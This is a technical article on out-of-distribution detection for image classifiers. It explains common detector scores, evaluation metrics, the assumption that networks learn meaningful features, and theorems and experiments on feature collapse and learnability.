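# Out-of-distribution detection and the assumption that networks learn meaningful features

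## How detectors use a network's features and what they assume

Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection is the task of recognising when an input to a machine-learning model comes from a different distribution than the model's training data. Inputs that come from the training distribution are called in-distribution (ID). Most research concerns image classifiers, which are networks that assign each picture to one class on a fixed list.

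A classifier with a fixed list of classes cannot answer "none of these" unless its developers add some check. *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a food classifier that receives a selfie and returns the name of a dish. Developers often build and test systems on the closed-world assumption that run-time data will come from the same distribution as the training data. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (Hodge, Paterson and Habli, 2025) describes how this assumption fails for vehicles and robots. For instance, a traffic-sign detector developed for the European market may encounter a Chinese sign.

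Classifiers do not reliably become unsure on unfamiliar inputs. In *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016) fed random noise to a classifier of handwritten digits, and the average probability of the predicted class was 91%. Because a wrong answer of this kind looks like any other answer, an OOD detector should flag the input first, so that a person or a fallback system can take over. If the detector accepts the input as familiar and the prediction is wrong, the failure goes undetected.

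### Kinds of shift

In covariate shift, the distribution $p(x)$ of inputs $x$ changes, but the distribution $p(y \mid x)$ of correct labels $y$ given an input stays the same. Hodge and colleagues give the example of a vision model trained on daytime images and then used at night. In semantic shift, the new inputs belong to classes absent from the training data.

Most work on OOD detection aims to detect semantic shift, because under covariate shift the correct class is still one of the classifier's options, and a good classifier should choose it. *OpenOOD v1.5* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2023), a widely used benchmark, therefore counts a blurry photograph of a dog as ID. The survey by Yang and colleagues mentions medical images as one exception, since a cautious developer may want predictions only for inputs that match the training data in every respect.

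Benchmarks seldom separate the two kinds of shift. They typically use one dataset as ID and another as OOD. With CIFAR-10 (small photographs of ten kinds of animal and vehicle) as ID and SVHN (photographs of house numbers) as OOD, both the subject and the look of the pictures change, so a detector can score well by responding to either.

Researchers also grade OOD inputs by how closely they resemble the training data, calling similar inputs near OOD and very different ones far OOD. For CIFAR-10, Zhang and colleagues list CIFAR-100, which has a hundred other classes of everyday things, as near OOD, and digits, textures and scenery as far OOD. For ImageNet-1K, a standard collection of photographs in a thousand classes, they found no clear ordering of the OOD datasets by meaning, so they sorted them by how badly existing detectors did on them. This makes the claim that near OOD inputs are harder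 to detect partly true by definition on ImageNet-1K.

### From an input to a score

An image classifier's encoder $e$ turns an image $x$ into a vector of features $z = e(x)$, usually the activations of the next-to-last layer. A final linear layer turns the features into logits $\ell = Wz + b$, one number per class, and the softmax function turns the logits into probabilities, $p_c = \exp(\ell_c) / \sum_j \exp(\ell_j)$.

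A post-hoc detector works on a trained network without retraining it. It computes a score from the features, the logits or both, and accepts the input as familiar when the score exceeds a threshold. The five scores below appear most often in the literature. The original papers use different sign conventions, but here a higher score always means a more familiar input.

The oldest is the maximum softmax probability, or MSP, which Hendrycks and Gimpel proposed as a baseline:

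$$S_{\text{MSP}}(x) = \max_c p_c$$

It measures how far the leading class outweighs the others.

Liu, Owens and colleagues (2020), in *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection*, replaced it with the (negative) energy:

$$S_{\text{energy}}(x) = \log \sum_c e^{\ell_c}$$

Energy measures the combined size of the logits, which one can read as the total evidence for all known classes. Inputs with similar maximum softmax probabilities can have very different energy scores. For example, logits of (2, 0, 0) and (12, 10, 10) both give a maximum probability of 0.79, because adding a constant to every logit doesn't change the probabilities, but their energy scores are 2.2 and 12.2. Liu and colleagues show a real example in which a CIFAR-10 image and a house number had maximum probabilities of 1.0 and 0.99, but energy scores of 11.19 and 7.11.

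MSP and energy are logit-based. Feature-based detectors go back one step and ask how far $z$ lies from the features of the training data. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*, compute the mean feature vector $\mu_c$ of each class and one covariance matrix $\Sigma$ for all classes together:

$$S_{\text{Maha}}(x) = -\min_c \,(z-\mu_c)^\top \Sigma^{-1} (z-\mu_c)$$

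This is the squared Mahalanobis distance to the nearest class mean, which measures displacement relative to the training data's spread in each direction. The formula suits features that form a Gaussian (bell-shaped) cloud around each mean. Lee and colleagues expect this because Gaussian classes with a shared covariance lead to class probabilities of exactly the softmax form. However, a softmax classifier's features need not be Gaussian.

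Sun, Ming and colleagues (2022), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Nearest Neighbors*, ran a statistical test on such features and found that they were not normally distributed. Their own score avoids the assumption. It scales every feature vector to length one, $\hat z = z/\lVert z\rVert$, and finds the $k$-th closest training vector $\hat z_{(k)}$:

$$S_{\text{kNN}}(x) = -\lVert \hat z - \hat z_{(k)} \rVert$$

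The score measures how sparsely training examples populate the neighbourhood of the input.

ViM, short for virtual-logit matching, combines features and logits. Wang, Li and colleagues (2022), in *ViM*, first move the origin of the feature space so that the bias $b$ drops out. They then find the $D$ directions that account for most of the training features and call their span the principal space $P$. Whatever part of a feature vector lies outside $P$ is its residual, $z^{P^\perp}$. The score is equivalent to

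$$S_{\text{ViM}}(x) = \log \sum_c e^{\ell_c} - \alpha \lVert z^{P^\perp} \rVert$$

where the constant $\alpha$ scales the residual so that, on average over training examples, it is as large as the biggest logit. ViM measures the evidence for known classes minus the amount of the feature vector that the usual directions leave unexplained.

Features are useful to a detector because every later step loses information. A network with 2,048 features and 1,000 classes has at least 1,048 independent directions in which the feature vector can move without changing any logit. The softmax then removes any constant added to all the logits. Features therefore contain at least as much information about the input as anything computed from them, but the features alone don't indicate which directions matter for the task. The weights $W$ contain some of that information, but a score based only on distances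 between features doesn't use them.

### Counting a detector's errors

Suppose a tester has 1,000 ID inputs and 1,000 OOD inputs, and sets the threshold so that the detector accepts 950 of the ID inputs. If the detector also accepts 530 of the OOD inputs, its FPR95 (false positive rate at 95% acceptance) is 53%. Lower is better. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, tested 14 ImageNet classifiers and found that logit-based detectors did worse than this example, with an average FPR95 above 60%.

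AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, doesn't require a threshold. It is the probability that a random ID input is scored as more familiar than a random OOD input. Suppose higher scores mean more familiar, and the ID inputs score 9, 7 and 4 while the OOD inputs score 6 and 2. The ID input has the higher score in five of the six possible pairs, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83. A score that doesn't depend on the input has an AUROC of 0.5.

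FPR95 depends on which class a paper treats as positive, but AUROC does not. Zhang and colleagues treat OOD as the positive class, so their FPR95 is the share of ID inputs that the detector flags when it catches 95% of the OOD inputs. Neither metric accounts for how rare OOD inputs are. If 100 inputs in 10,000 are OOD, the detector above raises 47 correct alarms and 495 false ones. *Detecting semantic anomalies* (Ahmed and Courville, 2019) reports precision and recall instead of AUROC for this reason.

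The same score can do well on one network and fail on another. Yang, Kim and Bahk (2026), in *CORE*, applied the nearest-neighbour score to three networks that had all learned ImageNet:

| Network | AUROC | FPR95 |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 (convolutional) | 0.730 | 69.5% |
| Swin-B (transformer) | 0.836 | 68.6% |
| ViT-B/16 (transformer) | 0.448 | 97.7% |

On the ViT, OOD images tended to score as more familiar than ID images. The experiments calibrated on only about 13 ImageNet images per class, which may be too few for a neighbour search, but this was true for all three networks. Training also affects detection. On CIFAR-10, Sun and colleagues kept the nearest-neighbour score but trained the network with an objective that pulls images of the same class together in feature space, and average FPR95 fell from 29.15% to 11.07%.

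### The assumption, in three parts

Distance-based detectors assume that OOD inputs lie relatively far from the ID data, as Sun and colleagues state explicitly. For semantic shift, this amounts to assuming that the network has learned meaningful features, which track the properties people would use to tell the relevant kinds of input apart. This assumption combines three separate claims.

- **Preservation.** The encoder preserves the difference between the familiar and the unfamiliar input.
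- **Distance.** A difference in meaning produces distance in feature space.
- **Weighting.** The score gives weight to the directions in which the difference shows.

Li and colleagues make a related distinction between "indistinguishable" features, which do not separate OOD from ID inputs at all, and "irrelevant" features, which obscure the useful directions. In their example, a classifier trained to tell cats from dogs is given an image of an airplane. Its training did not reward features that separate animals from aircraft. If the airplane shares the features that the classifier uses to tell cats from dogs, the classifier may confidently label it a cat or a dog.

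An example with only two features shows how the claims come apart. Take a single class with mean (0, 0), a variance of 4 in the first coordinate and 0.01 in the second, and no correlation between them. The standard deviations are then 2 and 0.1. Two test inputs arrive:

| Input | Features | Euclidean length | Squared Mahalanobis distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | (2, 0) | 2 | 2²/4 = 1 |
| B | (0, 0.3) | 0.3 | 0.3²/0.01 = 9 |

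A is much more unusual than B by Euclidean distance from the mean. B is more unusual by Mahalanobis distance, because it is three standard deviations from the mean and A is one. The nearest-neighbour score also ranks B as more unusual, because scaling the features to length one moves nearly every training point close to (1, 0) or (−1, 0), while B becomes (0, 1). ViM's residual gives the same ranking if the principal space is the first axis.

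Whether B should count as unfamiliar depends on what the second coordinate records. If it tracks the shape of an animal's ears, and all the training animals had similar ears, B is probably a new animal. If it tracks brightness, and all the training photographs came from one camera, B may be a familiar animal photographed with another camera. In the second case, the Mahalanobis score wrongly flags B and might miss a new animal at A. The training data can't distinguish these cases because their mean and variances are the same in both. It is hard to see how a detector could solve this weighting problem from ID data alone.

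In Sun and colleagues' CIFAR-10 tests, the Mahalanobis score on a single network had an FPR95 of 6.02% on one OOD dataset and 83.50% on another. To find out which kind of shift affects detector scores, Yang, Zhang and Russakovsky (2023), in *ImageNet-OOD*, collected 31,807 images from 637 new classes, in the same photographic style as ImageNet, and compared them with ImageNet-R, which shows familiar classes as drawings, sculptures and the like. Even when an independent encoder placed the two groups equally far from ImageNet, modern detectors reacted more strongly to the change of style than to the new classes. A better formula can recover some of the lost performance. In the *CORE* comparison by Yang and colleagues, a Mahalanobis variant that first scales the feature vectors to length one averaged an AUROC of 0.836 across five networks, against 0.745 for the original. The original score must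 have been using the features badly, since both versions used the same ones.

The distance claim can fail even when preservation holds. Suppose every image of an unfamiliar class lands very close to (1, 0.05). The squared Mahalanobis distance there is 0.5, while the average for training points in two dimensions is 2. The new class therefore lies inside the training cloud, closer to the mean by this measure than most ID inputs. The features still preserve the information needed to detect it, since someone with labelled examples of the class could draw a small circle around that spot and catch nearly all of it.

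Now set the second coordinate to zero for every input, in training and in testing. B lands on (0, 0), the class mean, and becomes the most familiar input possible. (The variance of zero has no inverse, so the Mahalanobis formula has to drop that coordinate; the distance is then 0.) No other formula does better. A score is a function of the features, and a function returns one value for one argument:

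$$e(x) = e(x') \;\Rightarrow\; S(e(x)) = S(e(x'))$$

If ID and OOD inputs differ only in the information the second coordinate used to carry, every score computed from the features has an AUROC of 0.5. Adding the logits does not help, since they are functions of the same features. Detection can also suffer when the information is only partly lost. In feature collapse, inputs that differ in a relevant way end up with nearly the same features, and ordinary variation can hide the remaining difference.

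When a network's final features don't distinguish OOD inputs from in-distribution ones, a detector can use features from an earlier layer. Lee and colleagues computed Mahalanobis scores at several depths of a network and found that low-level features often separated OOD inputs better than the final ones did. Using an earlier layer helps only if that layer still contains information that distinguishes the two.

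### Meaningful for what

The preservation claim concerns *relevant* differences, and Ahmed and Courville argue that the context in which someone uses the model determines which differences are relevant. Their example is a picture of a kitchen with a bed in the middle. The detector should flag this as an anomaly if the system classifies scenes, but the bed's odd surroundings should not matter if the system recognises objects. They write that wanting the object recogniser to become less certain in an unusual room means wanting a biased model. A good model should also tolerate differences in cameras and image compression. On their view, OOD detection is too broad to mean much without a stated context.

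Whether an encoder's features are meaningful therefore depends on the task. A scene classifier needs features that preserve the layout of a room, while an object recogniser can discard the layout and may work better without it. *Can We Ignore Labels In Out of Distribution Detection?* (2025) gives the example of photographs of the same face with different expressions. A photograph showing an expression absent from training is OOD for an expression classifier, even though almost everything else in the picture is familiar, but it is in-distribution for a system that identifies people.

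Even the list of classes may not settle whether an input is OOD. Yang, Zhang and Russakovsky imagine a classifier whose only classes are "dog" and "vehicle". A cat is OOD if those labels are taken literally, but if the classifier has in effect learned to separate animals from vehicles, a cat is just another animal, a covariate shift within a known class. The training images fit both readings equally well. The researchers left such cases out of their dataset, which is sensible for a benchmark, but someone who has deployed a classifier can't do the same.

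Some researchers prefer to define an input as OOD when the model misclassifies it, regardless of what the input shows. This definition matches what users fear. Yang, Zhang and Russakovsky recount that studies using it found no modern detector better than plain MSP. The definition suits a safety monitor but is less suited to other uses. For example, Ahmed and Courville mention biologists who want a photograph of an undiscovered species to reach an expert because it is new. These biologists aren't looking for photographs of known species that the classifier got wrong.

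### Features that only predict the labels

Training teaches an encoder features that predict the training labels, whether or not those features are meaningful. Ahmed and Courville give a contrived example: if only one of the animals in a dataset has fur, the encoder can identify it by fur texture and ignore its shape. The network will classify test images from the same source very accurately, but it will also classify a new furry animal with a very different shape as the one in the dataset.

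Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020), in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, call such rules shortcuts, meaning rules that do well on standard benchmarks but fail under harder conditions. People can see fur, but Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, argued that standard datasets also contain patterns that predict the labels very well but are brittle and incomprehensible to humans. They proposed that these "non-robust features" explain adversarial examples, which are images deliberately changed by a tiny amount to make a network misclassify them.

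Their account is still disputed. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) doubts that the patterns are useful in general, because a network should then be able to learn good representations from them alone. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) argues that some adversarial examples do not use such features and instead exploit blind spots in a particular set of weights. The dispute is mostly about how much the patterns explain. For OOD detection, we need only the weaker claim that a feature can be useful in training without tracking anything a person would use to tell a new class from an old one, which the fur example already shows.

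High accuracy is therefore poor evidence for the detector's assumption. Ahmed and Courville trained classifiers with one class held out, then tested whether MSP could detect that class. Test accuracy did not correlate with detection performance. Detection improved when the classifiers were also trained to predict how far an image had been rotated, a task that fur texture alone does little to solve. On STL-10, a small set of object photographs, this second task also raised accuracy from 85.51% to 88.98%.

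## What proofs say about information the network discards

The data processing inequality extends the earlier point about lost differences, that no score can recover them, to differences that the encoder removes only in part. Let $Y$ record whether an input is ID or OOD, let $X$ be the input, $Z$ its features and $S$ any score. Each step uses only the output of the step before, so

$$Y \to X \to Z \to S \quad\Rightarrow\quad I(Y;S) \le I(Y;Z) \le I(Y;X)$$

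In *An Information-Theoretic Framework for Feature Construction in Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Mondal, Xie and colleagues (2026) apply this chain to detectors that reshape a network's features before scoring them, for instance by clipping large values. Reshaping can make the information in $Z$ easier to use but cannot add to it.

The entropy $H(Y)$ measures uncertainty about $Y$, and is 1 bit for a fair coin and 0 for a constant. The mutual information $I(Y;Z) = H(Y) - H(Y \mid Z)$ is the amount by which knowing $Z$ reduces that uncertainty. Here $H(Y \mid Z)$ is the uncertainty about $Y$ that remains after learning $Z$.

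### From bits to errors

Fano's inequality converts missing information into a minimum error rate. Suppose ID and OOD inputs are equally likely, so that $H(Y)$ is 1 bit. With only two possible answers, the inequality reduces to

$$H_b(P_e) \ge 1 - I(Y;Z), \qquad H_b(p) = -p\log_2 p - (1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

where $P_e$ is the share of all inputs that the detector puts on the wrong side. If the features hold 0.1 bit about $Y$, then $H_b(P_e)$ must be at least 0.9. The function $H_b$ climbs from 0 at $p=0$ to 1 at $p=0.5$, and it reaches 0.9 at about $p=0.316$. No detector on these features can have an error rate below about 32%.

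| Information about ID/OOD in the features | Error rate is at least |
|---|---|
| 0 bits | 50% |
| 0.1 bit | 31.6% |
| 0.5 bit | 11.0% |
| 0.9 bit | 1.3% |

When ID and OOD inputs are equally common, a detector that rejects 5% of ID inputs and accepts a share $f$ of OOD inputs has an error rate of $(5\% + f)/2$. If the network's features carry only 0.1 bit of information about whether an input is ID or OOD, the detector's FPR95 therefore cannot fall below about 58%.

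The inequality shows that a detector must make many errors if the features hold little information, but many errors by one detector do not prove that the features hold little. *Domain Feature Collapse* (Yang, Kar and colleagues, 2025) reports an average FPR95 of 70.7% for the energy score and 12.5% for the Mahalanobis score on the same colon-tissue classifiers, with house numbers, textures and other unrelated pictures as OOD. If we treat each average as a single test with equal numbers of ID and OOD inputs, the energy result guarantees only 0.04 bit of information in the features, while the Mahalanobis result guarantees 0.57 bit. The researchers acknowledge that their experiments give lower bounds on the information and do not measure it.

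### The information bottleneck

The proofs that training removes information start from an idealised account of what training does. A representation $z$ of an input $x$ is *sufficient* for a label $y$ if $I(x;y \mid z) = 0$, meaning that someone who has $z$ would learn nothing more about the label from the original input. The untouched image is sufficient, and so is the bare correct label. A sufficient representation is *minimal* if one can compute it from every other sufficient representation, so that it contains nothing to spare. The information bottleneck loss favours such representations:

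$$\mathcal{L} = I(x;z) - \beta\, I(z;y)$$

The first term penalizes all the information $z$ retains about the input, the second rewards the information $z$ retains about the label, and $\beta$ sets the trade-off between the two.

In one example, each picture shows a circle or a square, coloured red or blue, and all four combinations are equally common. The label is the shape, and $\beta$ is 2.

| The encoder keeps | $I(x;z)$ | $I(z;y)$ | Loss |
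|---|---|---|---|
| Shape and colour | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Shape only | 1 | 1 | −1 |
| Colour only | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 |

When the target $y$ depends only on shape, the best encoder keeps the shape and drops the colour. The choice of $y$ entirely determines what compression removes. Mondal and colleagues use the same loss with the ID/OOD variable as the target, so compression removes everything except what helps detection. They have to make assumptions about the OOD distribution to do this, because ordinary class labels contain no information about it.

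### The label blindness theorem

Some developers train encoders without class labels, on a surrogate task derived from the images, such as recognising that two altered copies came from the same picture. *Can We Ignore Labels In Out of Distribution Detection?* proves that detectors built on such encoders must fail under a certain condition.

Suppose the input has two statistically independent parts, $x_1$ and $x_2$. The surrogate task depends only on $x_1$, and the classes that separate ID from OOD depend only on $x_2$. In photographs of faces, $x_1$ might be the person's identity and $x_2$ the expression. The theorem is that if $z$ is sufficient for the surrogate task and minimises the bottleneck loss, then $I(x_2;z) = 0$. The published proof has three cases, for $z$ depending on $x_1$, on $x_2$ or on both, but its core takes four steps.

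1. The encoder is deterministic, so everything in $z$ comes from $x$, and $I(x;z) = H(z)$.
2. Every sufficient $z$ holds the same amount of information about the surrogate label $y_1$. Sufficient representations therefore differ in loss only through $H(z)$.
3. $H(z)$ cannot be smaller than $I(z;y_1)$. It equals that minimum only if $z$ contains nothing beyond the surrogate label.
4. The best $z$ is then a function of $y_1$, which is a function of $x_1$, which is independent of $x_2$.

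Training on the ID classes alone might create a link between $x_1$ and $x_2$ that the full population lacks. A further lemma shows that this cannot happen when the training images are selected using only $x_2$. For example, if expression and identity are independent, a collection of smiling faces contains the same mix of people as a collection of all faces. As a corollary, the features hold no information about which classes were in the training set.

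The guarantee covers OOD inputs in general and may not hold for a particular test set. Cars differ from faces in $x_1$ as well, so a label-blind encoder may still separate them easily. A benchmark that pairs faces with cars would therefore not reveal the problem. The theory also doesn't cover models pretrained with labels.

An older result by Federici and colleagues (2020) is broader but less useful for detection. If one representation contains less information about the input than another, some label can be predicted from the fuller representation but not from the poorer one. Every encoder that compresses its input therefore loses the information needed to predict some label, though that label may have no practical importance. The label blindness theorem adds a condition that identifies the classes at risk.

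### The domain feature collapse theorem

In *Domain Feature Collapse*, Yang and colleagues argue that class labels create the opposite problem when the training data come from a single domain, such as one kind of medical scan. They divide the input into class features $x_y$ and domain features $x_d$, the smallest set of features that identifies the domain and is independent of $x_y$. Every training image has the same domain label, so $x_d$ does not help to predict the class. The theorem states that a sufficient $z$ that minimises the bottleneck loss has $I(x_d;z) = 0$, meaning that $z$ contains no information about the domain features.

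The proof is the same as the label blindness proof, except that the two parts of the input have different names. A representation that depends only on $x_d$ cannot predict the class, and one that depends on both parts has more entropy than predicting the class requires, which leaves only representations that depend on $x_y$ alone. The paper's example is Barney, a purple cartoon character, whom a classifier might label a dinosaur because the color purple never mattered in training.

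On this account, a classifier of tissue slides would be unable to detect that an image is not a tissue slide. The problem should be much smaller for datasets such as ImageNet, whose classes span many domains, so the features that identify a domain also help to predict the class.

### Ideal conditions and real networks

Both theorems assume full compression, but classifiers usually train on cross-entropy, which falls as the probability of the correct class rises and has no term that penalises extra information. Yang and colleagues treat supervised losses as variations on the bottleneck loss, but they concede that large networks with little regularisation may not reach the minimum.

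Full compression is an extreme assumption. By step 3 of the proof, it means that an encoder for ten classes maps all correctly labelled training images to only ten distinct vectors. Real features vary within each class, which is why the Mahalanobis score needs a covariance matrix. Mutual information also doesn't depend on how tightly the features cluster. If every training image keeps its own feature vector, however close to its neighbours, then $H(z) = H(x)$ and the encoder has discarded nothing in the theorem's sense.

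The independence of $x_d$ and $x_y$ is a second idealisation. The texture that distinguishes two kinds of tissue probably also distinguishes tissue from house numbers. If so, the features don't divide cleanly into $x_d$ and $x_y$, and the class features themselves may respond to an out-of-distribution image.

A more serious gap is that the theorems define information over the training distribution. If every training picture in the coloured-shapes example is red, colour is a constant with an entropy of 0, so keeping it does not raise the loss. The encoder that keeps shape and colour has a loss of −1, the same as the encoder that keeps only shape. Both satisfy $I(\text{colour};z) = 0$, because a constant shares no information with any variable. But when a blue picture arrives, only the encoder that keeps colour reveals the change.

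The published proof excludes variables with zero entropy, so the domain features must vary somewhat in training, as shades of red might. The domain label, which a detector needs, is still constant. An encoder that ignores every shade of red but maps anything blue to a distant region of feature space has the same training loss as one that ignores colour altogether. Any quantity defined over the training distribution is the same for both encoders, because they differ only on inputs that have probability zero under that distribution.

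Full compression could even make detection easy. If all training images land on ten points, a detector can flag any input that lands elsewhere, but the theorem does not determine where OOD inputs land.

The label blindness corollary has the same gap, since an encoder could merge the expressions in its training data and still respond to a new one. But the extrapolation is more plausible there than for single-domain data, where training gives the encoder no second domain to ignore. Training has pushed the encoder to ignore several expressions, and a smooth function that ignores those will probably ignore another.

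Both papers use Fano's inequality to cover partial compression, but the same difficulty arises. The inequality limits a detector's accuracy in terms of $I(Y;Z)$, computed over a mixture of ID and OOD inputs. A small $I(x_d;z)$ over training data does not imply a small $I(Y;Z)$ over that mixture. The theorems establish that single-domain training does not reward preserving domain information, which is weaker than the claim in *Domain Feature Collapse* that training "inevitably" removes it.

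### Optimisation or architecture

Yang and colleagues conclude from their theorem that optimisation guarantees the loss of domain features, whatever the architecture or hyperparameters. If they are right, replacing a convolutional network with a transformer would not help as long as the training data and labels stayed the same. Differences between architectures would only reflect how close each network came to the same bad minimum, and the features would be lost because of the combination of narrow data and class labels.

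The theorem cannot support this conclusion because its minimum is over all possible encoders, which assumes that the architecture has no influence rather than proving it. An invertible network, whose input can be recovered exactly from its features, has $I(x;z) = H(x)$ under any loss, so it can never reach that minimum. For other networks, the architecture helps determine how the encoder maps inputs outside the training set, which the theorem does not specify.

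*Beyond the Class Subspace* (Yang, Kar and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up by the same group, uses a small model to show what a proof about new inputs requires. Its inputs are $x = y\,a + s$, where the label $y$ is +1 or −1, $a$ is a fixed direction and $s$ is noise unrelated to the label. The encoder is linear, $z = Ax$, and the training loss includes weight decay, a penalty on large weights. If the noise perpendicular to $a$ is unrelated to the noise along $a$, any part of $A$ that responds to perpendicular directions increases the penalty without helping to predict the label. Otherwise, the encoder could use one to cancel the other. Under this condition, the best $A$ does not respond to perpendicular directions, so an OOD input that differs from a training input by a perpendicular shift $\delta$ gets the same features, since $A\delta = 0$.

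This argument applies to inputs outside the training distribution, but it depends on the architecture and a hyperparameter, both of which are irrelevant according to the stronger claim. The architecture matters because it is linear, which ensures that a direction ignored in training is ignored everywhere. The hyperparameter is weight decay. Without it, gradient descent never changes the encoder's response to a direction in which no training input has a component, so the random initial weights remain and a shift in that direction shows up in the features.

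### When features lie in a class subspace

*Beyond the Class Subspace* also makes a geometric argument that single-domain training concentrates the features in a few directions, so distance scores barely change when the domain does. The class means of $C$ classes, measured from the overall mean, span at most $C-1$ directions. For six classes and a ResNet-50, that is at most 5 directions out of 2,048. If images of the same class also have nearly identical features, almost all the variation lies in this *class subspace*.

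Write each feature vector as $z = z_\parallel + z_\perp$, where $z_\parallel$ lies inside the class subspace and $z_\perp$ outside it. Let $\tau^2$ be an upper limit on the average of $\lVert z_\perp \rVert^2$, the energy outside the subspace, and let $\varepsilon$ be the remaining difference between ID and OOD features inside it. Yang and colleagues state the following bound for the nearest-neighbour score:

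$$W_1\big(S_{\text{kNN}}(\text{ID}),\, S_{\text{kNN}}(\text{OOD})\big) \le \varepsilon + 4\tau^2$$

The left side is the Wasserstein distance, the average amount by which one would have to move the ID scores to reproduce the distribution of the OOD scores. (The original formula multiplies the right side by a constant of at most 1.)

The proof removes $z_\perp$ from every feature vector. By the triangle inequality, this changes the distance between two points by no more than the length of the part removed from their difference. ID and OOD features match to within $\varepsilon$ inside the class subspace, so their scores must nearly match too. The derivation in the appendix gives a term proportional to $\tau$. The $\tau^2$ in the theorem comes from a lemma about squared distances, but the score uses unsquared distances. The two terms differ by a factor of ten at $\tau = 0.1$, although the bound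 still shrinks to $\varepsilon$ as $\tau$ goes to zero.

The Mahalanobis score magnifies directions with little variance, which might help it avoid this problem, but developers often limit the magnification by adding a constant $\lambda$ to every variance before inverting the covariance matrix. In the earlier two-feature example, with variances of 4 and 0.01, setting $\lambda = 1$ changes the squared distance of input A from 1 to 4/5 = 0.8 and that of input B from 9 to 0.09/1.01 ≈ 0.09, so B now appears more familiar than A.

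Logit-based scores such as MSP and energy are even less sensitive to the part of a feature vector outside the class subspace. If the classifier's weights $W$ scale that part down by a small factor $\eta$, it affects these scores only through a term of order $\eta\tau$.

The bound requires both ID and OOD features to have little energy outside the class subspace, but training controls only the ID features. In the paper's measurements on conventionally trained networks, OOD features had more energy outside the subspace than ID features in 38 of 40 data splits. That energy could still be small in absolute terms, as the bound requires, but ViM's residual measures this same energy as a signal of OOD inputs.

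A small difference in scores doesn't imply poor detection. Suppose every ID input scores −0.001 and every OOD input scores −0.01. The Wasserstein distance is 0.009, but detection is perfect (AUROC = 1) because AUROC depends only on the order of the scores. Dividing all the features by a thousand would make the bound a thousand times smaller without changing that order. Predicting failure also requires knowing that the ID scores vary by more than the gap between ID and OOD scores. The researchers call their bounds diagnostic and don't claim that they are tight, or that no other score could recover the signal.

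### When detection is learnable at all

The results so far assume a given encoder. Learnability theory is about whether any algorithm could learn to detect OOD inputs from ID examples alone. Fang and colleagues posed this question formally in 2022 and found that detection can be impossible even under fairly strict assumptions. Garov and Chaudhuri revisited the question with a weaker definition of success in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection* (2025).

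In this setting, an algorithm is given a list of possible pairs of ID and OOD distributions, but not which pair is the actual one. It draws ID examples and must output a rule with an error rate close to the best possible. Detection is *uniformly learnable* if some fixed number of examples is enough for every pair on the list. It is *non-uniformly learnable* if the algorithm always stops and succeeds, but the number of examples it needs may depend on the pair, with no limit that holds for all pairs.

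| What the algorithm may assume | Non-uniformly learnable? | Uniformly learnable? |
|---|---|---|
| ID and OOD regions do not overlap | No | No |
| A gap of known size separates them | Yes | Yes, if the ID region has a known maximum size |
| No overlap, and the ID or OOD density changes gradually, at a known maximum rate | Yes | Yes, if the ID region has a known maximum size |
| No overlap, and the ID region is convex (two or more dimensions) | No | No |
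| No overlap, a convex ID region and an ID distribution with a density | Yes | No |

Each "no" means that an algorithm cannot succeed on every pair that meets the assumption, though it may succeed on a narrower list.

The first row may be surprising because a perfect rule exists whenever the two regions do not overlap. However, any finite set of examples leaves gaps between them where OOD inputs could lie. An algorithm that accepts inputs in these gaps risks accepting OOD inputs, while one that rejects them rejects much of the ID data. Garov and Chaudhuri prove that, if a share $\alpha$ of inputs is OOD, no algorithm can keep its expected error below $\alpha(1-\alpha)$ for every non-overlapping pair. This bound is 25% when half the inputs are OOD.

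Their proof also refutes a conjecture by Fang and colleagues that detection is learnable whenever a sufficiently simple class of rules contains a perfect one. The counterexample uses rules that each accept every number from 0 to 1 except one. This class has a VC dimension (a standard measure of a class's flexibility) of 1, about as simple as a class can be, yet detection is not learnable.

If a gap of known size $\tau$ separates the ID and OOD regions, however, an algorithm can tell them apart. (This $\tau$ is a distance and is unrelated to the energy above.) The algorithm draws a ball of radius $\tau$ around each training example and accepts any input that falls inside a ball. It rejects every OOD input, because all of them lie farther than $\tau$ from the training examples, and with enough examples the balls cover nearly all the ID data. This is the nearest-neighbour detector with $k=1$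 and a threshold of $\tau$, apart from the scaling of features to length one.

A detector that reads features needs a gap between in-distribution and out-of-distribution inputs in feature space. An encoder can create this gap by separating inputs that are close in pixel space. The data processing inequality allows this because it limits information, not distance. An encoder can also close an existing gap, which is called feature collapse.

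Compression also reduces the number of examples needed to learn. Covering a region of width $R$ in $n$ dimensions takes roughly $(R/\tau)^n$ balls. If the region is ten times as wide as the gap $\tau$, that is about 100 balls in two dimensions and $10^{2048}$ in the full feature space of a ResNet-50. Compressing the features into a few directions therefore makes it possible to cover the ID region with a realistic number of examples, although it may also remove the gap.

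The algorithm must also be given the size of the gap in advance. *Can We Ignore Labels In Out of Distribution Detection?* argues that in most real systems developers cannot even assume that ID and OOD inputs look different. A dataset of diseases compiled today contains no future diseases, and a new disease may closely resemble a known one on a scan.

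## Experiments that change the classifier's architecture

When an encoder maps unfamiliar inputs onto the features of familiar ones, it removes the difference that detection depends on. van Amersfoort, Smith and colleagues (2021) demonstrated this feature collapse in two dimensions in *On Feature Collapse and Deep Kernel Learning for Single Forward Pass Uncertainty*. They trained a network to separate two clouds of points, then passed a grid of unrelated points through it. The network squeezed the whole plane onto a single line. One grid point was far from both clouds in input space but landed on top of a class in feature space. Another network roughly preserved the relative distances between points. It used residual connections, which add a layer's input to its output, and spectral normalisation, which limits how far a layer's weights can stretch any input.

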